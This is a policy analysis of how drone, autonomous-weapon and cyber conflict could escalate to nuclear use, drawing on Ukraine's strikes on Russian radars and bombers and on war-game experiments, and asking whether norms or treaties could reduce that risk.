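# Autonomous-weapons rules and cyber norms as ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war

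## How a conventional or cyber conflict could turn nuclear

Autonomous-weapons rules and cyber norms are international limits on two kinds of non-nuclear force. A few have been agreed, but most are only proposed. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. A cyber operation is an intrusion into another party's computer systems, either to spy (exploitation) or to disrupt or damage (attack). Diplomats have negotiated over both mainly to protect civilians and the services they rely on. The idea that such rules might also lower the risk of nuclear war depends on the claim that a war beginning with drones, missiles or malware can end in the use of nuclear weapons, even if neither side wanted that at the start.

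Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that all nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in artificial intelligence and autonomy for military use. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) reviewed the diplomacy on such technologies and found some progress on civilian harm, critical infrastructure and the reliability of military AI, but none on nuclear escalation.

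### What nuclear deterrence depends on

Nuclear command and control (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Its early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect incoming missiles. NC3 differs a good deal between countries. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), which summarises a workshop of fifty specialists at Stanford, describes an American system full of decades-old equipment, a Chinese one that adds modern technology to a much simpler base, and a North Korean one that outsiders can hardly assess.

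Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that weaknesses in command and control undermine the assumption, common in writing on nuclear strategy, that this capability is easy to obtain, since a missile that survives an attack is of little use if the government cannot get an order to the missile's crew.

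Acton (2020) notes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that the United States openly plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. It would do this through counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces, and by intercepting any weapons that survive and are launched. Specialists dispute whether this could work, but an opponent's belief that it might is enough to create a risk of escalation.

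SIPRI divides escalation to nuclear use into three kinds, according to intention: deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. In deliberate escalation, a state means to escalate, as when a government losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent nobody foresaw. For example, a state might bomb a radar to get its aircraft through, and the opponent might take the loss as the opening of a nuclear attack. Accidental escalation follows from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) mentions an exercise in which US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

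### Why minutes matter

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Blair worked out how American officials would spend that time.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust and send the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America |
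| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order |
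| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to think. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. The schedule also assumes that the missiles come from the far side of the world. Missiles from submarines near the coast would land in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, before the president had decided anything. The Congressional Research Service (2024), citing Blair, notes that nobody can reverse the launch order after it goes out.

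The time pressure comes from launch on warning, a policy of firing back on the evidence of sensors, before the enemy's first warheads explode. American officials usually speak of "launch under attack". Its purpose is to save missiles in fixed silos, which an attacker can target in advance. Submarines at sea do not need it. The National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental research group, obtained and published records showing that some people inside the US government, including the White House adviser William Odom, criticized the policy. They feared accidental launches and a war that nobody could control. Successive administrations kept the option anyway.

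China is now acquiring an "early warning counterstrike" capability, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Its satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. To guard against false alarms, the United States requires two different kinds of sensor, normally satellite and radar, to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably lacks a firm rule like this. Chinese researchers seem more interested in quickly merging data from many sensors into a single assessment, which makes it harder to tell whether two independent instruments detected the same thing. Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy rules out high confidence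 in these conclusions.

A state that plans to launch on warning has particular reason to fear anything that blinds its sensors or corrupts their data. Non-nuclear conflict could lead to nuclear use in four ways, most of which involve this fear.

### An attack that harms nuclear forces or their warning systems

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, communications or bases, so that an attack on one also harms the other. Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, traces the term "entanglement" to the political scientist John Steinbruner, who pointed out in 2000 that radars vital to Russia's nuclear deterrent would be close to any fighting in Central Europe, so even a minor war there could reach them.

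Acton gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and conventional missiles and can trigger missile defences. Suppose Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences keep shooting them down. Russia would then have a sound military reason to attack the satellites. The United States would be less able to detect a nuclear strike, and might conclude that one was coming. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

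Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls a strike an "incidental attack" if the attacker seeks a conventional advantage but also harms the enemy's nuclear capabilities. He thinks the danger is growing. Antisatellite, cyber and precision weapons have improved, and the United States now relies more on equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, as Russia and China probably do. American cost-cutting after the Cold War also removed backups. All three militaries are developing plans to attack each other's command systems in a conventional war.

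*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three pressures that could lead a state to use nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack. The first is crisis instability, a state's fear that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them soon. This fear is strongest in states that doubt their second-strike capability. The second is misinterpreted warning, in which the target mistakes an attack made for conventional reasons, such as one on its satellites, for preparation for a nuclear strike. The third is the "damage-limitation window", in which a state that hopes to blunt an enemy's nuclear strike may act early because it is about to lose the sensors it would need. In a preface added later, Acton says he does not believe the United States could strip Russia or China of a second strike. He argues that leaders may still be reluctant to give up the option of limiting damage,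 partly because they may not understand how badly it would work.

Under any of these pressures, a frightened government may first issue threats or disperse its mobile missiles rather than launch immediately, and those steps raise the chance of nuclear use later.

Some analysts dispute this argument. In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa call the "use it or lose it" logic false and note that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without setting off a nuclear war. A 2024 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank, observes that few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Recent events also fit the sceptics' view. Ukrainian drones struck Russian warning radars and bombers in 2024 and 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

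This evidence should lower one's estimate of the risk, but it is not conclusive. Flying a bomber that could carry nuclear bombs is a much milder act than blinding an opponent's warning satellites. The point about authorisation does not rule out inadvertent escalation, which, as SIPRI defines it, can end with a leader authorising a launch after misreading earlier events. Acton's scenario is a large conventional war between the United States and Russia or China, for which there is no historical record.

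### An intrusion that the target misreads

A state that finds hostile code in a nuclear network has to work out what the code is for, and Acton gives several reasons to expect mistakes. Analysing malware takes time, and a crisis may not allow enough of it. Even if analysts establish that the code can only spy, whoever planted it could use the same vulnerability to install destructive code. Discovery also proves to the target that its defences have failed, whereas a state that hides its missile launchers from satellites can go on hoping that the camouflage works. A state that finds an intruder in its command network may therefore infer that an attack on its forces is near.

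Real operations show the same ambiguity. The U.S. Department of Defense states that the access Chinese hackers gain for espionage can later be used for an attack, and it describes the Volt Typhoon campaign, which penetrated American infrastructure, as building capabilities for a future crisis or conflict. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of American and Chinese practice, examines this kind of preparatory intrusion. It acknowledges that some scholars have found little evidence that cyber capabilities affect conflicts between states at all, but concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a US–China crisis "cannot be dismissed".

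A state may also get the blame for an intrusion into nuclear networks that it did not intend or did not carry out. Malware aimed at a conventional military network can spread into a nuclear one, particularly where the two share equipment. Or someone else may be the intruder. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. According to a White House official whom Acton quotes, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the mistake could not have had nuclear consequences. But China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to probe American nuclear systems, and in a confrontation with one of them, Washington might mistake another's intrusion for its opponent's.

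A worried government could mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage, because a skilled cyberattack might stay hidden until a launch fails.

### Automated forces that clash faster than leaders can intervene

The major powers are building weapons that could fight with little human direction. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) lists uncrewed American ships and submarines meant to fire missiles, armed drones that would escort crewed aircraft, and Russian and Chinese counterparts. When two such forces meet, they may interact in ways that neither side's designers tested, and too fast for any commander to follow. Even the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which favoured these weapons, warned in 2021 that their "unchecked global use" could cause unintended escalation and crisis instability.

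SIPRI argues that decision-support systems, which sift data and recommend responses, can also shorten the time commanders take to decide and make them more likely to act, especially when nobody can see how the system reached its recommendation. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

This path to nuclear use is longer than the other three. Two drone fleets sinking each other's vessels do not threaten any state's nuclear deterrent, but their clash becomes a nuclear danger if it starts or widens a war between nuclear powers before their leaders can stop it. Autonomous weapons add to nuclear risk more directly if they can hunt for missile submarines or mobile launchers. That ability makes them counterforce weapons, and the state they threaten has cause for alarm before any fighting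 starts.

### Delegated or automated launch

A government that fears losing its leaders or its communications can arrange in peacetime for its nuclear weapons to be fired without them. One method is predelegation, which gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Another is to remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, so that an enemy cannot disable the weapons by hacking the locks. Both methods make retaliation more certain but also make a mistake more likely. An officer with authority to respond to an attack could mistake a local communications failure for one. Acton considers cyber threats particularly hazardous because they may lead a state to predelegate to officers who can issue a launch order without any electronics, and those officers are junior and numerous. He notes that the United States no longer predelegates.

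Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to keep a system that would launch nuclear retaliation by itself. They cite an article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against one. In a different use of autonomy, Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate by itself after deployment.

Launch on warning is also part of this path, as a milder response to the same fear. States make all these choices based on what they believe their rivals could do to them, so a rule on drones or hacking would help only if it made those beliefs less alarming.

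### What a norm or a treaty could change

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it may be voluntary. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. Norms are usually easier to agree on because parliaments don't have to ratify them and states don't have to settle every definition, but this also makes them easier to abandon. Klare expects any progress to begin with non-binding accords and to reach treaties only as trust grows.

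Voluntary promises can have some effect. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for their companies. Three years later an American counter-intelligence agency assessed that Chinese cyber activity had fallen, which Acton takes as evidence that norms can work. He expects governments to have an even stronger incentive to comply with norms meant to prevent nuclear war. That may be too hopeful, because the temptation to cheat would also be stronger. A government at war would value knowing where its enemy's missiles are more than any trade secret.

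Rules of either kind could help in three ways. First, they can forbid an act. In *For Better or for Worse*, for example, Acton suggests an agreement not to test antisatellite weapons above a certain altitude, where the most important warning and communications satellites orbit. A prohibition does not prevent malfunctions, however, and entanglement makes it hard to draft. Commanders would have to spare useful targets if it covered satellites that also serve the conventional war, but exempting those satellites would leave out the equipment in Acton's example.

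Rules can also make an act easier to interpret. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such launch since 1980, and told the United States and several other governments beforehand. China did not tell Japan or the Philippines, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Advance notice gives officers watching a warning screen a harmless explanation for what they see, even though it doesn't prohibit any launches.

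Finally, rules can give rivals a channel to explain their actions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. On Blair's timeline, a president would have to call during the same few minutes available for deciding whether to fire. A channel is therefore most useful earlier, when a radar has stopped working or an intruder has been found in a network but no missile is in the air.

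## Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian nuclear-related targets, 2024–2025

The war in Ukraine is the closest there has been to a test of these arguments. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radars that would warn Russia of a nuclear strike, and in June 2025 they destroyed some of the bombers that could deliver Russian nuclear weapons. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but the United States, which arms it, has them.

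### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

Drones hit the early-warning station at Armavir, a city in southern Russia east of Crimea, on 22 or 23 May 2024 (accounts differ). The station has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of some 6,000 km, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. On 26 May another drone flew more than 1,100 miles to attack a similar radar near Orsk, by the border with Kazakhstan. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images showed damage to at least one of the Armavir radars. At Orsk the images showed signs of fire around the station but no damage to the radar.

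An unnamed Ukrainian official said that military intelligence had carried out the attacks for a conventional military purpose, to stop Russia tracking Ukrainian operations in the south. An unnamed American official replied that the two sites had played no part in the war (*US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations*, Washington Post, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, 2024).

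The physics mostly supports the American account. Acton calculated that, because of the curvature of the earth and the height of the antennas, Armavir could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and drones or aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. Ukraine had just received longer-range ATACMS ballistic missiles from the United States and was firing them at Crimea, so the radar may have had some value as a target. But those missiles were already getting through while the radar worked, as Acton (2024) points out in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*. Armavir is therefore a weak case of entanglement, and Orsk is barely one at all, since its radar covers the Middle East and western China. When asked why Ukraine had attacked Orsk, the Ukrainian official said only that Russia had turned all its capabilities against Ukraine.

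Washington complained to Kyiv. The American official worried that Russia might think it was losing the ability to detect a nuclear attack, even though the United States had no intention of launching one. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado, said that Moscow also wrongly believes Washington directs Ukraine's targeting. Some Russian statements were consistent with his claim. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated online that the Americans had known about the attacks or even directed them. On 3 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused the United States of irresponsibility for failing to prevent the attacks and warned of an "asymmetrical response". Three days later, Acton saw no sign of one.

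Acton thought the physical loss was probably small, because Russia's warning network has some redundancy. He was more concerned that if Russia feared more attacks on its radars, and thought Washington was behind them, it might raise the alert level of its nuclear forces or step up its threats to deter them. He thought Russia was unlikely to use nuclear weapons, because doing so would be disproportionate. But if Russia were less sure of its sensors, it would also be more likely to act on a false alarm.

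### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, launched drones by remote control from cargo trucks inside Russia. Meduza's *Ukraine says it destroyed dozens of Russian warplanes* (2025) lists four airfields that were attacked: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the Arctic north-west, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in central Russia. The main targets were Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons. Throughout the war, Russia had used its heavy bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine. Footage from one drone shows it passing under a cruise missile already hanging from a Tu-95's wing, according to Janes (2025), a defence publisher.

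The SBU claimed 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed, about a third of Russia's fleet of cruise-missile carriers. Russia acknowledged fires at two bases and claimed to have repelled the other attacks, as National Security Journal reports. Independent counts fall in between:

- RFE/RL confirmed the destruction of at least 11 strategic bombers from video and satellite images, according to Ukrinform's *Operation Spiderweb*.
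- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* puts the number of aircraft destroyed at 15 on satellite evidence, and at up to 23 if drone footage is included.
- American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025).

Some of the gap comes from counting different things. The SBU's total includes damaged aircraft, and a hole in a wing may not show in satellite images. Crews also remove wrecks, and The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) notes that they had already cleared one away at Olenya by 4 June. Even so, the American estimate of aircraft hit is only half the Ukrainian figure.

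The Independent's *Ukraine's drone attack on Russian warplanes was a serious blow* puts Russia's bomber fleet before the attack at about 60 Tu-95s, 50 to 60 Tu-22M3s and fewer than 20 of the newer Tu-160s. By that count, 11 bombers are a little under a tenth of the fleet. Russia can't build replacements of the same types because production of the Tu-95 and Tu-22M ended after the Soviet Union broke up.

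It is less clear how much of the operation ran without human control. Janes describes the aircraft as FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot normally steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Such drones can also carry software that holds their course or completes the attack if the signal drops, and satellite images of burnt-out bombers do not show whether a pilot or software was guiding the drones. For the Orsk attack, the distance suggests that the drone navigated most of the way by itself towards coordinates entered beforehand, as cruise missiles have done for decades.

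### Russia's published conditions for nuclear use

Russia revised its nuclear doctrine between the two attacks. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November, lists five conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use. The table compares both attacks with these conditions, although the radar strikes came six months before the new text.

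| Condition | Radar strikes, May 2024 | Spiderweb, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable data on a ballistic-missile launch against Russia or its allies | Not met | Not met |
| Use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or its forces abroad | Not met | Not met |
| Action against critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Arguable: the radars support a nuclear response, but the network has some redundancy | Arguable: the bombers are part of the nuclear forces, but land- and sea-based missiles remained |
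| Conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus | Hard to argue | Hard to argue |
| Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the border | Not met: the attacks were small | Not met: the drones took off inside Russia |

The third condition matters most here, but it was not new. Acton noted in June 2024 that the doctrine then in force already allowed nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command and control. The main change was to the fourth condition, which now requires only a critical threat to sovereignty or territory. The 2020 version had required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The 2024 text also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both,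 which would let Moscow hold Washington responsible for a Ukrainian drone strike.

None of the conditions commits Russia to using nuclear weapons. The president makes that decision, and the doctrine's principles of deterrence include uncertainty about when and where Russia might use them. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, interprets the revision as an attempt to frighten NATO governments out of supporting Ukraine, and judges that it did not increase the danger of nuclear use in this war.

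In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in a law journal that Ukraine and its Western backers had "formally" created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, but that events had not yet made one immediately necessary. TASS's *NATO, Ukraine creating threats to nuclear security, NPT*, which summarises the article, does not report which attacks he meant. He also wrote that the president weighs any response against the harm actually done, but claimed elsewhere in the article that in some situations the president would be obliged to use nuclear weapons.

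### Strikes since Spiderweb

Ukraine has continued to hit forces and factories connected with Russia's nuclear arsenal. In February 2026 it struck the Votkinsk plant, about 1,400 km from the border, with Flamingo cruise missiles. According to Glavred's *ЗСУ рознесли цех заводу, де виробляють "Орєшніки"* (2026), the plant makes the shorter-range Iskander-M and Oreshnik missiles and the Topol-M, an intercontinental missile that carries a nuclear warhead. Satellite images in Dagens' *Russian Tu-95 bomber destroyed in Ukrainian attack on Engels air base* confirm that a drone strike on the Engels-2 air base in July broke the tail off a Tu-95. A second strike there in August wrecked another Tu-95, reportedly a training aircraft.

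Russia has responded in part by moving its bombers. Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (2026) cites a satellite-imagery analyst who counted 39 Tu-95s and 11 Tu-160s at Ukrainka, a base in the Russian Far East, on 11 September. Five of the Tu-95s had arrived from Olenya two days earlier. The obvious explanation is that Russia wanted them further from Ukrainian drones, but a similar move during a crisis with the United States could look like preparation for war.

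Ukrainian forces are also hunting mobile ballistic-missile launchers. In late November the defence minister said they had hit 16 in several months, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says it struck a major Russian air base, damaging five planes*. Russia uses these launchers against Ukraine and carries its intercontinental missiles on different ones, but finding a vehicle that keeps moving is a similar task in both cases. Ukraine does not appear to have attacked another early-warning radar of the Armavir type.

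### How much Russia's restraint proves

The sceptics have good evidence. Over more than two years, Ukraine damaged part of Russia's warning system, destroyed bombers that Russia cannot replace and bombed a factory that makes Russian intercontinental missiles. Russia issued warnings but kept fighting with conventional weapons. This shows that leaders do not always use nuclear weapons when an enemy attacks their nuclear forces.

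But few people expected nuclear use to be that likely, and a short run of attacks without it is weak evidence about small probabilities. If the two radar strikes, Spiderweb, Votkinsk and the two attacks on Engels each had an independent 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, all six would pass without it less than 2 per cent of the time, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. With a 10 per cent chance, all six would pass without nuclear use about 53 per cent of the time, and with a 1 per cent chance, about 94 per cent. The record therefore can't distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a negligible one, and a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war would matter a great deal. The attacks were also not really independent, because the same Russian leaders made every decision in the same war, so they provide less evidence than six independent trials would.

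The identity of the attacker matters more than the number of attacks. A disabled warning radar is frightening because a nuclear strike may follow, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. To fear such a strike, Russia had to believe that the United States was behind the drones and was preparing to attack, even as Washington publicly distanced itself from them. In a war between Russia and the United States, the state that damaged the radar would also have the missiles the radar was meant to detect. Acton asks American officials to imagine how they would react to an attack on one of their own warning radars.

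Russia's restraint is decent evidence of how a nuclear power responds to limited attacks by a non-nuclear state, but weak evidence of how it would act in a crisis with another nuclear power. After a missile strike on Kapustin Yar, a major Russian missile-testing range, the Ukrainian commentator Oleksandr Kovalenko concluded that Russia's nuclear doctrine was fit only for wiping oneself with. An American or Chinese planner who drew the same lesson would run some risk, because the case differs from their own in the most important respect, which is that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

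### Limits on autonomy and limits on targets

A rule on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented either operation, because Ukrainian officials had chosen the radars and air bases in advance. If software guided some of the drones on their final approach, a strict rule might have covered that part of the flight. Such a rule could have made the attacks harder, because drones that need a signal are easier to jam and Russia is good at jamming. Ukraine could still have sent remotely piloted drones, or cruise missiles as it did at Votkinsk.

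The law of armed conflict would not have stopped the attacks either. It allows attacks on objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Bombers that launch missiles at Ukraine plainly qualify. A military radar normally does too, although the advantage from hitting the one at Orsk is hard to identify. These rules are designed to protect civilians, so they do little to reduce the risk that Russia will misread an attack on a military radar.

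A limit on targets would have applied directly to these strikes. Alperovitch proposed one in May 2024, saying that nuclear command-and-control and early-warning sites "should be off-limits". By Acton's analysis, Ukraine would have lost little by sparing the radar at Armavir and nothing by sparing the one at Orsk. But a rule that also protected bombers would have required Ukraine to leave alone the aircraft that were bombing it, and would have let Russia protect any conventional weapon by giving it a nuclear role as well. A workable rule would therefore probably cover warning radars and command posts but not bombers in use against the other side.

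Even this narrower rule would lead to a dispute over facts. Ukraine would presumably want an exception for radars used in the conventional war, and the American and Ukrainian officials disagreed about whether the one at Armavir was.

In 2024, Ukraine's main arms supplier enforced an informal limit on its strikes, with uneven results. According to leaked American documents described by the Anchorage Daily News, Ukraine dropped planned attacks on Moscow in early 2023 at Washington's request. American objections to strikes on oil refineries had less lasting effect, and by November 2026 renewed attacks had cut Russian refining by 45 per cent in about a month. Ukraine appears to have avoided early-warning radars since May 2024, perhaps partly because of the American complaint, or perhaps because the radars were not worth another long-range drone. In a direct war between the United States and Russia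 or China, no outside supplier could apply that kind of pressure, so the two sides would have to agree on the limit themselves, preferably before the fighting began.

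## War games and experiments on drones, autonomy and cyber attack

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a large conventional war, so researchers have to use fictional crises to study how one might turn nuclear. In a war game, people play officials or commanders in a fictional conflict and decide what to do next. In a survey experiment, randomly assigned groups read different versions of the same story and each person chooses a response. If the versions differ in only one detail, such as whether a lost aircraft had a crew, a large gap between the groups' answers probably comes from that detail.

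### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether having a crew on board explains this kind of difference.

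His players were 28 people with military experience, half of whom knew air defence or drone operations. He assigned them at random to seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre, and gave them 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. In the scenario, an American ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that all four people on board were dead.

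All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, while none of the drone teams did. The drone teams preferred steps such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, escorting later flights with fighters or moving them away from the border. They also joked about the loss, with one officer asking, "Where do you bury the survivors?" Players who had lost a crew talked about an obligation to respond, and two of their three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies, although they knew this could widen the fighting.

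Luck is a poor explanation for the split, even with only seven teams. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft group only 1 time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment with 158 American military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

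Drone teams still worried that ignoring the attack would invite more, and one threatened to use force next time. Lin-Greenberg expects a state to run out of patience if it keeps losing drones. In a separate game, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they thought retaliation was unlikely. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about his later book, adds that governments are also more willing to send drones into a dispute. Drones may therefore cause more incidents but make each one less dangerous, and the experiments do not establish which effect is larger.

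The drone in the game was unarmed and remotely piloted, so it never chose a target or killed anyone. A rule against weapons that select their own targets would not cover such drones, so states would keep whatever benefit comes from losing a machine instead of a crew. States would lose that benefit under a broader rule that pushed militaries back towards crewed aircraft.

### Machines that set the pace

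RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game in which players controlled autonomous forces. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used these settings to signal resolve and commitment during the conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

These two findings are more worrying together because a commander may let weapons fire without approval to look determined, even if the battle doesn't require it, and this removes the pause in which the commander might notice that the opponent is backing down. Wong and colleagues think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, especially signals meant to calm a conflict. If a rule required a human to approve each attack, commanders could no longer show resolve by letting weapons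 fire without approval and would have to find a slower way.

The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A plausible reason, based on Lin-Greenberg's results, is that an opponent has less to fear from shooting down a machine. But Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory, and these conclusions come from one game. Without a second game using slower machines, nobody can tell how much of the escalation was due to speed rather than to the particular players and scenario.

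Another game, in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), put national security specialists in a crisis between the United States and China set in 2026. In the second round, the American president uses a new autonomous weapon regardless of what the players recommended, and it misfires and causes casualties among China's maritime militia. The players then advise on what the United States should do. The game therefore examines accidental escalation only from the side whose weapon malfunctioned. China's decision would probably be more dangerous, because its government would have to judge whether the misfire was an accident, but nobody played that part.

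### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams. The game ran in eleven settings, including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and an online version. About 70 per cent of the players were American and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only about one in six had nuclear expertise.

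Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which has a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength called "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and says it will defend its territory by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering a nuclear first strike. Teams chose from sixteen actions and wrote a plan for each scenario.

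The designers randomly gave each team a cyber weapon, a weakness, both or neither. The weapon would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. The weakness meant that Other State had the same kind of weapon against the team.

The teams with a weakness were slower to use nuclear weapons than the other teams. Acton's argument about crisis instability suggests they should have been the quickest, since they might soon lose the ability to use them.

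| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | Planned a cyber attack on nuclear command (second scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30%, counted together with the teams that had neither | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | See the row above | 0% |

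No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent of teams did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the four groups were about the same size, that is roughly nine teams, and the odds against all nine having the weapon by chance are more than 500 to 1. But the difference between 21 and 11 per cent is only about three teams, so it is weak evidence on whether a team with the weapon is more careful when it also has a weakness.

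### Why confidence was more dangerous than fear

The cyber weapon changed what players thought they could achieve. Attacking an opponent's missiles is normally very risky because the opponent can fire back any that survive. If a cyber attack stops all launches for a while, aircraft or special forces may have time to destroy the missiles before the effect wears off. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks. Twenty of them relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with physical attacks, and only four planned physical attacks without it. One team planned to disable Other State's nuclear command, bomb its nuclear weapons, retake the lost territory and compel a surrender. Teams with such plans also tended to put their own nuclear forces on alert, probably because they expected retaliation.

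Many players also considered a cyber attack less escalatory than bombing because it was covert. But a government whose launch network fails during an invasion could conclude that a nuclear strike is about to follow, and in a war with only one enemy it would hardly need to trace the hackers to know who was responsible. No one played Other State, so the teams never had to deal with its reaction.

The weakness calmed players by making them doubt that their own nuclear weapons would work. A team that can't count on retaliating has good reason to avoid a nuclear exchange. In the teams with only the weakness, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. No team cited fear of the weakness in its written plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

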